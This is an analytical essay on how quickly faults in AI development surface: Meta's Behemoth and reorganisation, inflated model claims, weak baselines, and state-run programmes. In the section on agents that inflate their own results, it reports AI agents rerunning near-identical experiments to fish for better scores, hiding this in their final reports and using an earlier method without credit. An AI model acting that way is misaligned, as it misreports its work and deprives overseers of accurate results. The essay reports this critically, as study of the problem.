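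Some of the difficulty also seems to have appeared only in the large model. Meta ran small-scale experiments, and its April announcement reports that hyperparameters chosen with its method transferred well across changes in model size, batch size and the amount of training data. Other parts of the recipe did not transfer. When engineers fine-tuned the smaller Maverick on example answers, they discarded just over half of the examples as too easy, but for Behemoth they had to discard 95 per cent. They also had to rebuild much of their reinforcement learning system. The loss from changing the routing could likewise have been larger in Behemoth than in any small model, and even a competent team might have missed a problem with duplicates in a vast new collection of web pages.

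Hindsight makes the case against the managers look stronger than it is. People explaining a failed run look for missing ablations and usually find some, because no team tests everything. Few people look as hard at successful runs. OpenAI spent a year on trial runs and, if SemiAnalysis is right, still overlooked copied code that a text search would have found. The sources on the two companies also differ. OpenAI's engineers were describing their own work after a release they were proud of, while most of what is known about Behemoth comes from leaks and outside analysts after it had failed.

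Even so, neglect explains more of Behemoth's trouble than hidden faults do. A few small runs could have exposed the faults in chunked attention and the untested design choices, but a project with nobody to choose between rival plans would have had trouble acting on the results. Changing the routing and the data during the run would also have made late warnings harder to interpret, since engineers could no longer simply compare the loss with an earlier forecast.

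Quick feedback therefore did not expose the bad management by itself. A manager who skips an experiment gets no bad result, and to senior executives the project looks much like one in which the experiment went well. But a chief executive who cannot judge a routing method can still ask to see the ablation and notice, without any expertise, that there isn't one. Saddam Hussein had no equally simple question to ask Iraq's nuclear scientists, although he could have asked how much enriched uranium they had produced.

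### How quickly Meta responded

Meta changed the leadership of its AI work about a month after the press reported Behemoth's delay. The nuclear and fusion projects described earlier took much longer to change course.

| Project | Sign of trouble | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | Reported delay, May 2025 | New head of AI, June 2025 | About 1 month |
| Huemul fusion reactor | Disputed claim, March 1951 | Reported closure, December 1952 | About 20 months |
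| Iraq's bomb project | Little progress from 1981 | New head, May 1987 | About 6 years |
| X-ray laser | Disappointing test, December 1985 | Missile defence office stops requesting money, spring 1992 | More than 6 years |

The two intervals do not measure quite the same thing. Meta's managers knew about the trouble before newspapers reported it, because they had already missed the April target, and the decisions that caused it must have been made even earlier. Even if the real delay was a year, it was still short by comparison. A fast decision is not necessarily a good one, either. Hymans argues that Hussein Kamel, the new head of Iraq's project, made it worse.

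A good part of the pressure on Meta came from commercial rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weights reasoning model that reportedly cost far less to train than its competitors. ETCentric's *Meta Unveils Multimodal Llama 4 Models, Previews Behemoth* quotes a report that the news put Meta into "panic mode". Patel and colleagues also think Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was alarmed mainly by losing the lead in open-weights models to DeepSeek. Users could compare the released Llama 4 models directly with competing models, and were already arguing over Meta's leaderboard scores.

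No one inside Meta could withhold this feedback. Zuckerberg did not need to understand attention or trust the Llama team's reports, because anyone could download R1 and try it. Saddam and Perón could not make such a comparison, because no rival offered them a bomb or a fusion reactor to inspect. Zuckerberg could also act on what he learned, because he controls most of Meta's voting shares and had plenty of money. SemiAnalysis estimated his typical offer to a researcher at $200 million over four years. Many of the recruits came from the laboratories that were ahead, whereas a nuclear programme can rarely hire its competitors' designers.

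### What the new organisation produced

Meta's reorganisation took far longer to show results than to announce. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) reports another reshuffle in August 2025. Meta then created a separate applied AI unit in March 2026. Many observers took the new unit as a sign that Zuckerberg was hedging his bets, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that staff felt disoriented by the abrupt changes.

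The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, almost eleven months after the reported delay to Behemoth. Meta kept it small so that engineers could check the design and training method before building larger models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it the first step on a scaling ladder. The company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining system. It then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

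SemiAnalysis had found this discipline missing at Meta, but better management may not explain all of the tenfold saving. A year of progress across the field separated the two models, and Meta had hired people who knew how other laboratories worked. Muse Spark also trailed three leading rivals on a test of advanced science questions, scoring 89.5 per cent against their 92.7 to 94.3 per cent, and Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and long tasks. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis's review a year after its first report, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) noted that Muse Spark trailed two open-weights models on most tests. They were optimistic about Meta's progress but did not expect it to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2026.

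On 12 October, fourteen months after the overhaul began, Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it described as the next step on the ladder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports the best results yet on several tests of personal and professional assistance. Meta's engineers also compared scores on the kinds of task they had trained for with scores on kinds they had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for a later version of Muse Spark predicted, which Meta attributes to the larger underlying model. On 15 October Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims a lead over other American open-weight models but not over Chinese ones.

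Meta went from a failed flagship model to a competitive series in about a year and a half. But it also spent billions of dollars on new staff and was building five data-centre sites of at least a gigawatt each, so its recovery is not enough to tell how much the more careful experiments contributed.

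## How quickly are inflated claims about AI models exposed?

Outsiders never got to test Behemoth because it was not released. When a developer releases a model, anyone with suitable computers can repeat the advertised tests. In three prominent disputes of 2024 and 2025, somebody publicly challenged the developer's claim within four days. Finding out what had happened took longer, and one dispute remains unsettled.

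### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small company that made an AI writing tool, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's top open model. He and Sahil Chaudhary, whose company generated training data, had further trained one of Meta's Llama models to detect and correct errors in its own output. They reported scores that rivalled those of the best closed models, including 99.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

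That score alone was suspicious, because more than 1 per cent of the official answers in GSM8K were wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly should have scored below 99 per cent.

Shumer had published the model's weights, so other people could run it. Within about two days Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported that the published model did worse on a test of general knowledge than the ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version over the internet. It did better, but the testers could not check which model was running, and some users thought it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary later denied this. Shumer apologised on 10 September, five days after the announcement.

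Chaudhary published a fuller account on 2 October. A bug in the grading program had inflated two of the scores. Fixing it lowered the GSM8K score from 99.2 to 95.2 per cent and the score on a set of competition problems from 79.7 to 70.8 per cent. These were still the developers' own figures. Tests of the published weights had discredited the original claim within days. Tests of the private version briefly revived it, because testers had to take the developers' word for what they were testing.

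### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised the model's rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

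Maverick's entry scored 1,417 and ranked second on the leaderboard. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", as its announcement acknowledged, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Users and reporters noticed within about a day. The organisers then published samples of the entry's answers, which many readers found long-winded and ingratiating. They also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd about six days after the launch.

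Outsiders found almost at once that the two versions differed, and nobody disputes this. An anonymous post also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, but Meta denied it and nobody has proved it. Nine months later, in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

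Selective reporting of private tests was less visible and took longer to uncover. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on an image leaderboard.

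The researchers identified the private models partly by collecting about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including answers that described the model's identity. They combined these with other records covering two million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor of Meta. Cohere's staff had complained to the organisers in November 2024 that one of the company's models appeared in too few contests, and learned about the private testing during the discussions that followed. The study came out five months after the complaint.

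Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the models are identical. Suppose each score has a random error of about 10 points because the number of votes is limited. On average, the higher of two scores will be about 6 points too high, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

The researchers tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

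The size of Meta's advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. The organisers disputed the simulation, arguing that when a company picks the best of several different models, it is partly picking a model that really is better. This is a fair objection to the simulation, but it does not apply to the experiment with identical copies.

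Companies can also learn what voters like from the questions visitors ask, and a company that enters more versions collects more of those questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. A high rank can therefore accurately reflect the votes and still give a misleading impression of the model's general quality.

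### Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The claim had commercial value because American export controls restrict China's access to Nvidia's chips, and Huawei wanted to show that Ascend chips could replace them.

On 4 July an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub alleged that Huawei had instead started from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller open-weights model made by Alibaba. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the case on behalf of a group called the Honest AGI Community. It is unclear who they are. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the GitHub author was anonymous and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

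The alleged method is upcycling, in which engineers copy parts of a finished model into several experts and continue training. Upcycling leaves the attention layers largely intact, so Yoon and colleagues looked for traces of Qwen there. Each attention layer contains four large tables of parameters. They calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers spread. This gave them four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, then measured the correlation between their shapes, where 1 is a perfect match.

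The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the study's twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also detected some models already known to derive from others, including a Llama model that Nvidia had trained further and a mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own models.

A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because smooth curves often correlate strongly even when neither was copied from the other. For example, a line that rises steadily with depth has a correlation of about 0.97 with a curve that rises with the square of depth. Most other pairs of models scored lower, which suggests that such coincidences are not typical. But models within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods might also produce a high score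 without copying. Yoon and colleagues had only one documented case of upcycling to compare with Pangu.

Some commentators on Chinese forums argued that comparing standard deviations was not enough to establish a model's origin. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) later reported that the method was 99.6 per cent accurate on a benchmark of related and unrelated models. However, the benchmark lacks models that developers have enlarged, which is what Huawei allegedly did, and the method does not give the probability that a match arose by chance. A version of the paper dated February 2026 still lists Pangu Pro MoE as a model of "unclear origin".

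Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied the allegation on 5 July, one day after the analysis appeared, saying it had not continued training another company's model. The critics had also found a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's files. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the lab's reply that it had used some open-source code and marked the copyright as the licences required. This reasonably explains the notice, since borrowing code does not mean borrowing trained parameters, but it does not explain the correlation.

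The GitHub analysis later disappeared, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* found an archived copy. Anonymous posts then alleged that Huawei had continued training rivals' models and managed its research badly. In March 2026, Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reported that Wang Yunhe, the laboratory's director and head of the Pangu language models, had left after nearly nine years. Wang had reportedly founded a company that makes AI agents. Nobody has authenticated the posts or established a link between the dispute and Wang's departure.

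Huawei has not adequately explained the similarity. But Yoon and colleagues also accuse Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggest that core staff probably knew. Their measurements cannot show either. Copies of the model saved early in training could help settle the matter, and Huawei would have them if it trained the model as it says. The dispute over India's hydrogen bomb stalled for a similar reason.

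| Claim | Who checked it | What they could use | First public challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B's test scores | Testing firm and users | Weights, then a private version | About 2 days | Apology after 5 days, partial explanation after 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick's rank | Users, reporters and organisers | Weights and the leaderboard entry's answers | About 1 day | Released version ranked 32nd after about 6 days |
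| Pangu's independent origin | Pseudonymous group | Weights and code | 4 days | Huawei's denial after 5 days, origin still disputed |

### Weak baselines that lasted for years

These three claims were unusually easy to catch because each concerned a famous new model that many people wanted to test. Researchers much more often claim that a new method works better than an old one. To check such a claim, someone has to tune the old method properly, which is dull and seldom earns much credit. Inflated claims of this kind have survived for years, even where experiments cost little to run.

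Metric learning is a well-documented example. Researchers in this field train a network to place similar images close together, such as two photographs of the same species of bird. Over about four years, papers claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of methods a decade older. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim retested the methods and found the real improvement was "marginal at best".

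Many of the papers had given the new method a better network than the old method, or other advantages unrelated to the idea they were testing. Many also lacked a separate set of images for tuning. They used accuracy on the final test to choose settings or decide when to stop training, which inflates a score much as choosing among private leaderboard entries does. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning, most of the differences between methods disappeared.

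These networks were small enough for a university laboratory to train repeatedly, and the images were public, so any researcher in the field could have run the comparison years earlier. But researchers publishing a new method had little reason to improve the old one, and reviewers rarely repeated experiments.

Weak baselines were a problem in other fields too. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found that ordinary LSTMs, when properly tuned, beat several newer designs for language models. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 recent methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older techniques often beat six of those. When Wen and colleagues retested exaggerated optimiser speed-ups in 2025, they still found weak baselines.

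This is worrying for AI laboratories, because most of their small-scale experiments also compare a new method with an old one. How quickly outsiders exposed Reflection 70B is therefore a poor guide to how soon a laboratory will notice an unfair ablation. A laboratory has a stronger incentive than a university group to catch such errors, because it will pay for the full-scale run, but the individual researcher may still benefit more from a success than from a fair test.

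### AI agents that inflate their own results

Agents can now run many more experiments than people can, and some have misreported the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a study in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access.

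OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain by a generous measure, apparently by copying older methods, but its version slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported progress. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their logs show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

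Newer models did better at the task, but they seem to have learned about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra used a partial copy of that method, without attribution, to get the highest score. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

The test covers only one invention, so it cannot establish how often agents do this, but it does show that selective reporting is easier when experiments are quick to run. Requiring every result to come with a count of all the runs behind it would remove much of the incentive, provided the count comes from the computer system and not from the agent's report.

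Owen and Bye caught the inflation because Epoch AI's staff had the complete logs and checked each result themselves. Such checking takes time, which undercuts the benefit of using agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of research agents use narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. Its two case studies instead gave agents the central questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the work. The agents completed the engineering unaided, but the authors rejected both results. An organisation without such experts could easily have accepted them.

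### Access, motive and an agreed measure

Outsiders who can run a model can quickly expose an inflated claim about it, and they may not need its weights. *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026) compared how often different models gave each possible one-word answer to the same questions. Two samples from the same model typically differed by 0.140 on the study's scale. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, differed from an open Qwen model by only 0.141. *Forty Questions* (2026) used a different set of questions and found that each of these two models was the other's nearest match.

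Neither study proves that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen. Writer's system adds text to each question, which may affect the answers, and there may be other innocent explanations. Further training can also hide a real relationship. For example, Nvidia openly built one of its models from Llama, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

A model's weights allow stronger tests of its origin. Zhang and Goldstein's test relies on the fact that a network's internal channels begin with random values, and that training largely preserves the resulting arrangement. If the channels of two models line up, the models almost certainly share a starting point, because training on the same data does not by itself align them. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, the test showed no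 significant link to the original, but after 4.8 billion it matched all 896 channels. The test can establish that two models are related, but it cannot yet reconstruct the order in which members of a family developed.

Someone also needs a reason to check the claim. Cohere had a commercial reason to investigate the leaderboard, and enthusiasts wanted to know whether Reflection 70B was worth using. These investigators are not neutral, so it helps if others can repeat their work. In the Pangu dispute, Alibaba was the obvious investigator, but it had made no comment when zhangxinyue wrote about the case. It may have had little to gain, since its licence allowed others to build on that Qwen model, and the argument was mainly about whether Huawei had been honest.

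Finally, the developer and the critic need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on a public set of puzzle games with the benchmark's official software, and 38.3 per cent with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Both figures are accurate, and each side could publish a different one in good faith.

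Even experienced outside evaluators can lack a good measure of a model's abilities. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that none of its figures for how long a task the model could complete were robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but it relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

Inside a laboratory, researchers already have the model, and managers can choose a measure before an experiment starts. Making sure that someone has a motive to test a claim properly is harder. If the person who proposes an idea also tunes the old design it has to beat, that person has little motive to tune the old design well. Weak baselines lasted for years in metric learning under the same conditions. A manager can easily reduce this risk by assigning the old design to someone who wants it to win.

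## Would a state-run or secretive AI programme get the same feedback?

A researcher in a government laboratory can train a billion-parameter model for about $270 and see the result as quickly as a researcher in a private company can. The cost, delay and fidelity of the experiment depend mainly on the chips and the method. But a ruler who pays for the work is unlikely to read loss curves, and hears about the results from managers whose jobs may depend on the news being good.

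Fast experiments can make it easier to write a flattering report. If a laboratory tests 200 ideas every quarter and none of them works, but 5 per cent look like improvements by chance, its managers have about ten apparent successes to report each quarter, all supported by real data. A nuclear programme that tested once in three years could hardly have produced such a list.

### What a ruler can check

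A ruler who doubts the managers can compare their model with a rival's. An aide could download an open-weights model, put the same hundred questions to both, hide which model gave each answer, and ask people to choose the better one. If the models were equally good, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of people preferring the rival's answer on 60 or more questions. The comparison takes no technical knowledge and reveals nothing to outsiders, so a secret programme could use it too. Governments already test foreign models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and found it the most capable Chinese model at that time.

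Such a comparison can show that a model is weak, but not that a team has lied about where it came from. A team could download a rival's model, train it a little further, present it as its own and do well. Scores on public tests also go out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, so a target a ruler sets at the start of a project may mean little by the end.

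Published methods also help, because a new programme can start from a recipe that already works. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the compute cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million. The South Korean start-up that built the model had fewer than 30 people and 768 Nvidia chips. At that price, a government can fund several competing teams and compare their results instead of relying on one chief scientist's promises.

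### K2 Think

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), named after the president of the United Arab Emirates, released K2 Think with the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported in *K2-Think* that the system, with only 32 billion parameters, matched or beat much larger open models at mathematics, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. They acknowledged that they had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

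A separate language model first wrote a plan for solving each problem. K2 Think then produced three answers, and another model compared them in pairs to pick the best. The 32 billion parameters do not include these two extra models, and the rival models answered without them. But Cheng and colleagues also published scores for their model alone, so readers can work out how much difference the extra models made.

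| System | Average over all problems | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with helpers | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think model alone | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

Without the helpers, K2 Think comes last on both measures, behind an Nvidia model of the same size. Even with them, its lead depends on how the four tests are averaged. Cheng and colleagues counted every problem equally, and 173 of the 263 problems came from Omni-MATH-HARD, a test made up of olympiad questions. If the four tests count equally, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 both finish ahead of it.

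Within days of the release, researchers at ETH Zurich published a critique. They objected to the unequal help and reported that about half of the Omni-MATH-HARD problems had also appeared in K2 Think's training data. Earlier that year, the group's *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a test built from new competition problems to avoid such overlap.

K2 Think's published lead over GPT-OSS 120B was only 0.8 points. If half of the olympiad problems were in K2 Think's training data, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points on those problems would be enough to produce that lead. GPT-OSS may also have been trained on some of them, since they were public, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not released its training data.

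A reader could find one error in the report without any expertise. The discussion of programming says that K2 Think, with a score of 64.0, did much better than the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, which it says scored 42.2. In the results table on the same page, GPT-OSS 20B scores 73.2, and the 42.2 belongs to a different model.

The Emirati government could have had a free independent opinion of its laboratory's claim within a week, because the laboratory had published the model, the code, the training data and a breakdown of the results. A secret laboratory could have sent the government the 68.0 figure and nothing else.

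Later releases were more careful. In December 2025 the university published a larger base model of its own. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) says outsiders could inspect the training code, the composition of the data and saved versions from midway through training, among other things. The following month the university built a new K2 Think on that base. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the team removed test problems from the training data and had the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluate the model. The university also narrowed its claim, now calling K2 Think the strongest reasoning model among those with fully open data and code. The announcement does not mention the ETH critique, so the university may have planned these changes anyway, but they directly address the criticism about training data.

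### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to develop a general-purpose model that the country could run without depending on a foreign laboratory. It chose five teams that August and gave them chips, data and money. It planned to judge them about every six months and eliminate the weakest until two remained. The whole budget is about $350 million, according to Kan and colleagues.

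The teams had to train their models from scratch, and outsiders began checking whether they had. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another Korean AI start-up, alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model by the contestant Upstage, was derived from a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity between some parameters of the two models' normalisation layers.

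That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. It is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Engineers usually set these parameters to 1 at the start of training, and the values tend to stay positive. If two unrelated lists each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity will be about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 0.97, only because both lists average 1. A correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it would be close to zero for these two lists.

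Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, made essentially this argument the next day at a public meeting in Seoul, which the company streamed on YouTube. Upstage also disclosed the model's full training record. Digital Today reported that many in the field, including a researcher at the internet company Kakao, found the accusation unpersuasive. Ko apologised on 3 January and said he had published the claim before checking it further.

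The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model began with a similar comparison of parameters and is still unresolved. Upstage ended its own dispute in two days, mainly because it had a record that would have been hard to invent overnight and was willing to show it. A secret programme could show such a record to a ruler's inspectors, but the ruler would have to find inspectors who understood it and had no stake in the outcome.

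The evidence against Naver Cloud, another contestant, was stronger. Developers compared its model's vision encoder, the part that processes images, with the one in Alibaba's Qwen. Lee (2026), in *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent. Naver did not dispute this. The Asia Business Daily quoted the company as saying it had "strategically adopted a proven external encoder", and Naver added that it could switch to its own.

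On 15 January the science ministry disqualified Naver. In the briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that using outside encoders was common, but that Naver had used the borrowed parameters without training them further. Naver had disclosed this in its technical report. The ministry had received no question about the matter beforehand, and it received Naver's explanation that it had its own encoders only after the judging had ended. The ministry cleared Upstage and SK Telecom, which had faced complaints about how they credited earlier work.

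Naver had therefore disclosed what it did, and the argument was over whether the rules allowed it. Kan and colleagues write that the government settled the rule on borrowed components only after the teams had submitted their models. Ryu did not specifically deny this, but promised clearer standards for the next round. The accusation was easy to make and confirm, and the company eventually did the work it had skipped. In June 2026 Naver Cloud (2026) described a smaller model with vision and audio encoders that it had built itself.

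### When the patron is the judge

The ministry's judgement was harder to check than the companies' models. In August 2026 it judged four teams and eliminated Motif, which had joined after the first round. Motif 3 had the highest score of the four teams' models on Artificial Analysis's public index, with 47 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

According to the Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of experts for 35 and ordinary users for 25. The ministry did not publish the teams' scores, but it disclosed the gaps between the best and worst teams, which were 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 with the experts and 5.0 with the users. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came first on benchmarks and last on the other two. If so, it could have led any rival by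 at most 4.0 points on benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.4 on the other two parts combined.

There are reasonable arguments for such a result. The government wanted a model that Koreans would use, and the other three teams had products or partners through which they could reach users. The ministry considered the public index too narrow and a Korean agency's benchmark, which also covers Korean language, safety and reliability, more complete. A high public score can also come from training a model for the test, but when the ministry asked about this, the agency responsible said there was no evidence of systematic memorisation.

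The other parts of the judging are more open to doubt. The 185 users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favoured famous names. The experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which large companies can more easily make promises about and anyone can easily exaggerate. Ryu said that the users' scores had not been decisive, yet attributed Motif's elimination mainly to a lower score for usability. Both statements could be true if the experts had also marked Motif down for usability, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the scores.

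Motif formally objected on 27 August. Money Today's *Detailed release of evaluation scores required* (2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores and a new evaluation, after officials had reportedly said that its model reasoned less well than its benchmark results suggested. Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling". That is probably too strong, given how close the totals were, but Motif's request for the scores seems fair, because the losing engineers can learn little from a contest that withholds them.

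South Korea is also a country where a state patron can easily run a programme well. In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable on Hymans's book, Michael Chase of the US Naval War College named South Korea and Japan as countries whose institutions would probably let them manage a nuclear project well. The Korean ministry had to answer reporters' questions and accept formal objections. A personal ruler who chose a favourite's model over a better one would not have to do either.

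### Scientists' motives and secrecy

Hymans mainly blames failed bomb projects on rulers who damaged their scientists' autonomy and motivation, and getting results faster does not restore either. A ruler can order a thousand experiments a month, but engineers who expect to be punished for bad news will choose experiments that are unlikely to produce any.

AI projects may be somewhat less exposed to this than bomb projects were. Hymans was writing about large workforces that had to stay committed for many years, whereas Motif Technologies split off from its parent company in February 2025 and published Motif 3 in July 2026. A ruler would therefore have fewer people to keep motivated, and for less time. But a team of 30 can lose much of its knowledge if three or four people leave, and good AI researchers have plenty of offers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior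 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A programme that also forbids its staff to publish takes away an ordinary reward of a scientific career and makes it harder for them to show other employers what they can do. Some will leave early for that reason, and the ruler may mistake their departures for disloyalty.

Secrecy also excludes the outsiders who found most of the faults described above. The ETH researchers did not work for MBZUAI, and the developers who compared Naver's encoder with Qwen's were not ministry inspectors. Nobody had to appoint them or know in advance what they would look for. A state can replace some of them with a second team that reports separately, much as Livermore and Los Alamos checked each other. AI is cheap enough for many states to afford this. But both teams would depend on the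 same ruler, and if their members trained in the same place, they would probably share some mistaken assumptions.

The Emirati and Korean programmes both published their models, so anyone can describe their errors. A secret programme that fooled its patron would leave no public record. The known cases therefore probably make state-backed AI look easier to check than it usually is.

### Fewer chips

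Feedback also depends on having enough chips. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

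Moonshot is a private company, but a state programme with the same shortage would face the same delay. It would be able to discover faults that appear only in the full-scale run once a year instead of twice, and its managers could report progress for twice as long before anyone could compare the finished model with a rival's.

Even a programme with little compute could still run plenty of small experiments, but it would have to give up the larger steps of a scaling ladder. Suppose a team plans a full-scale run of 10,000 units of compute and prepares with runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units, which total 1,111. With only a tenth of that total for preparation, it could complete only the first three runs, and would have to extrapolate a hundredfold from the largest instead of tenfold.

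The team could avoid this by building a smaller model. If the full-scale run used 1,000 units, the three remaining experiments would again leave only a tenfold gap. Scarce chips therefore harm feedback most when a ruler insists on a model as large as the leading ones and managers cut experiments to free chips for it.

A programme can also save compute by copying others' work. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still spent about seven times as much on other research as on its final training runs. If it could skip half of that research, each release would need about 56 per cent as much compute as before, which would nearly make up for losing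 half its chips. The company's spending suggests that it has not managed this so far.

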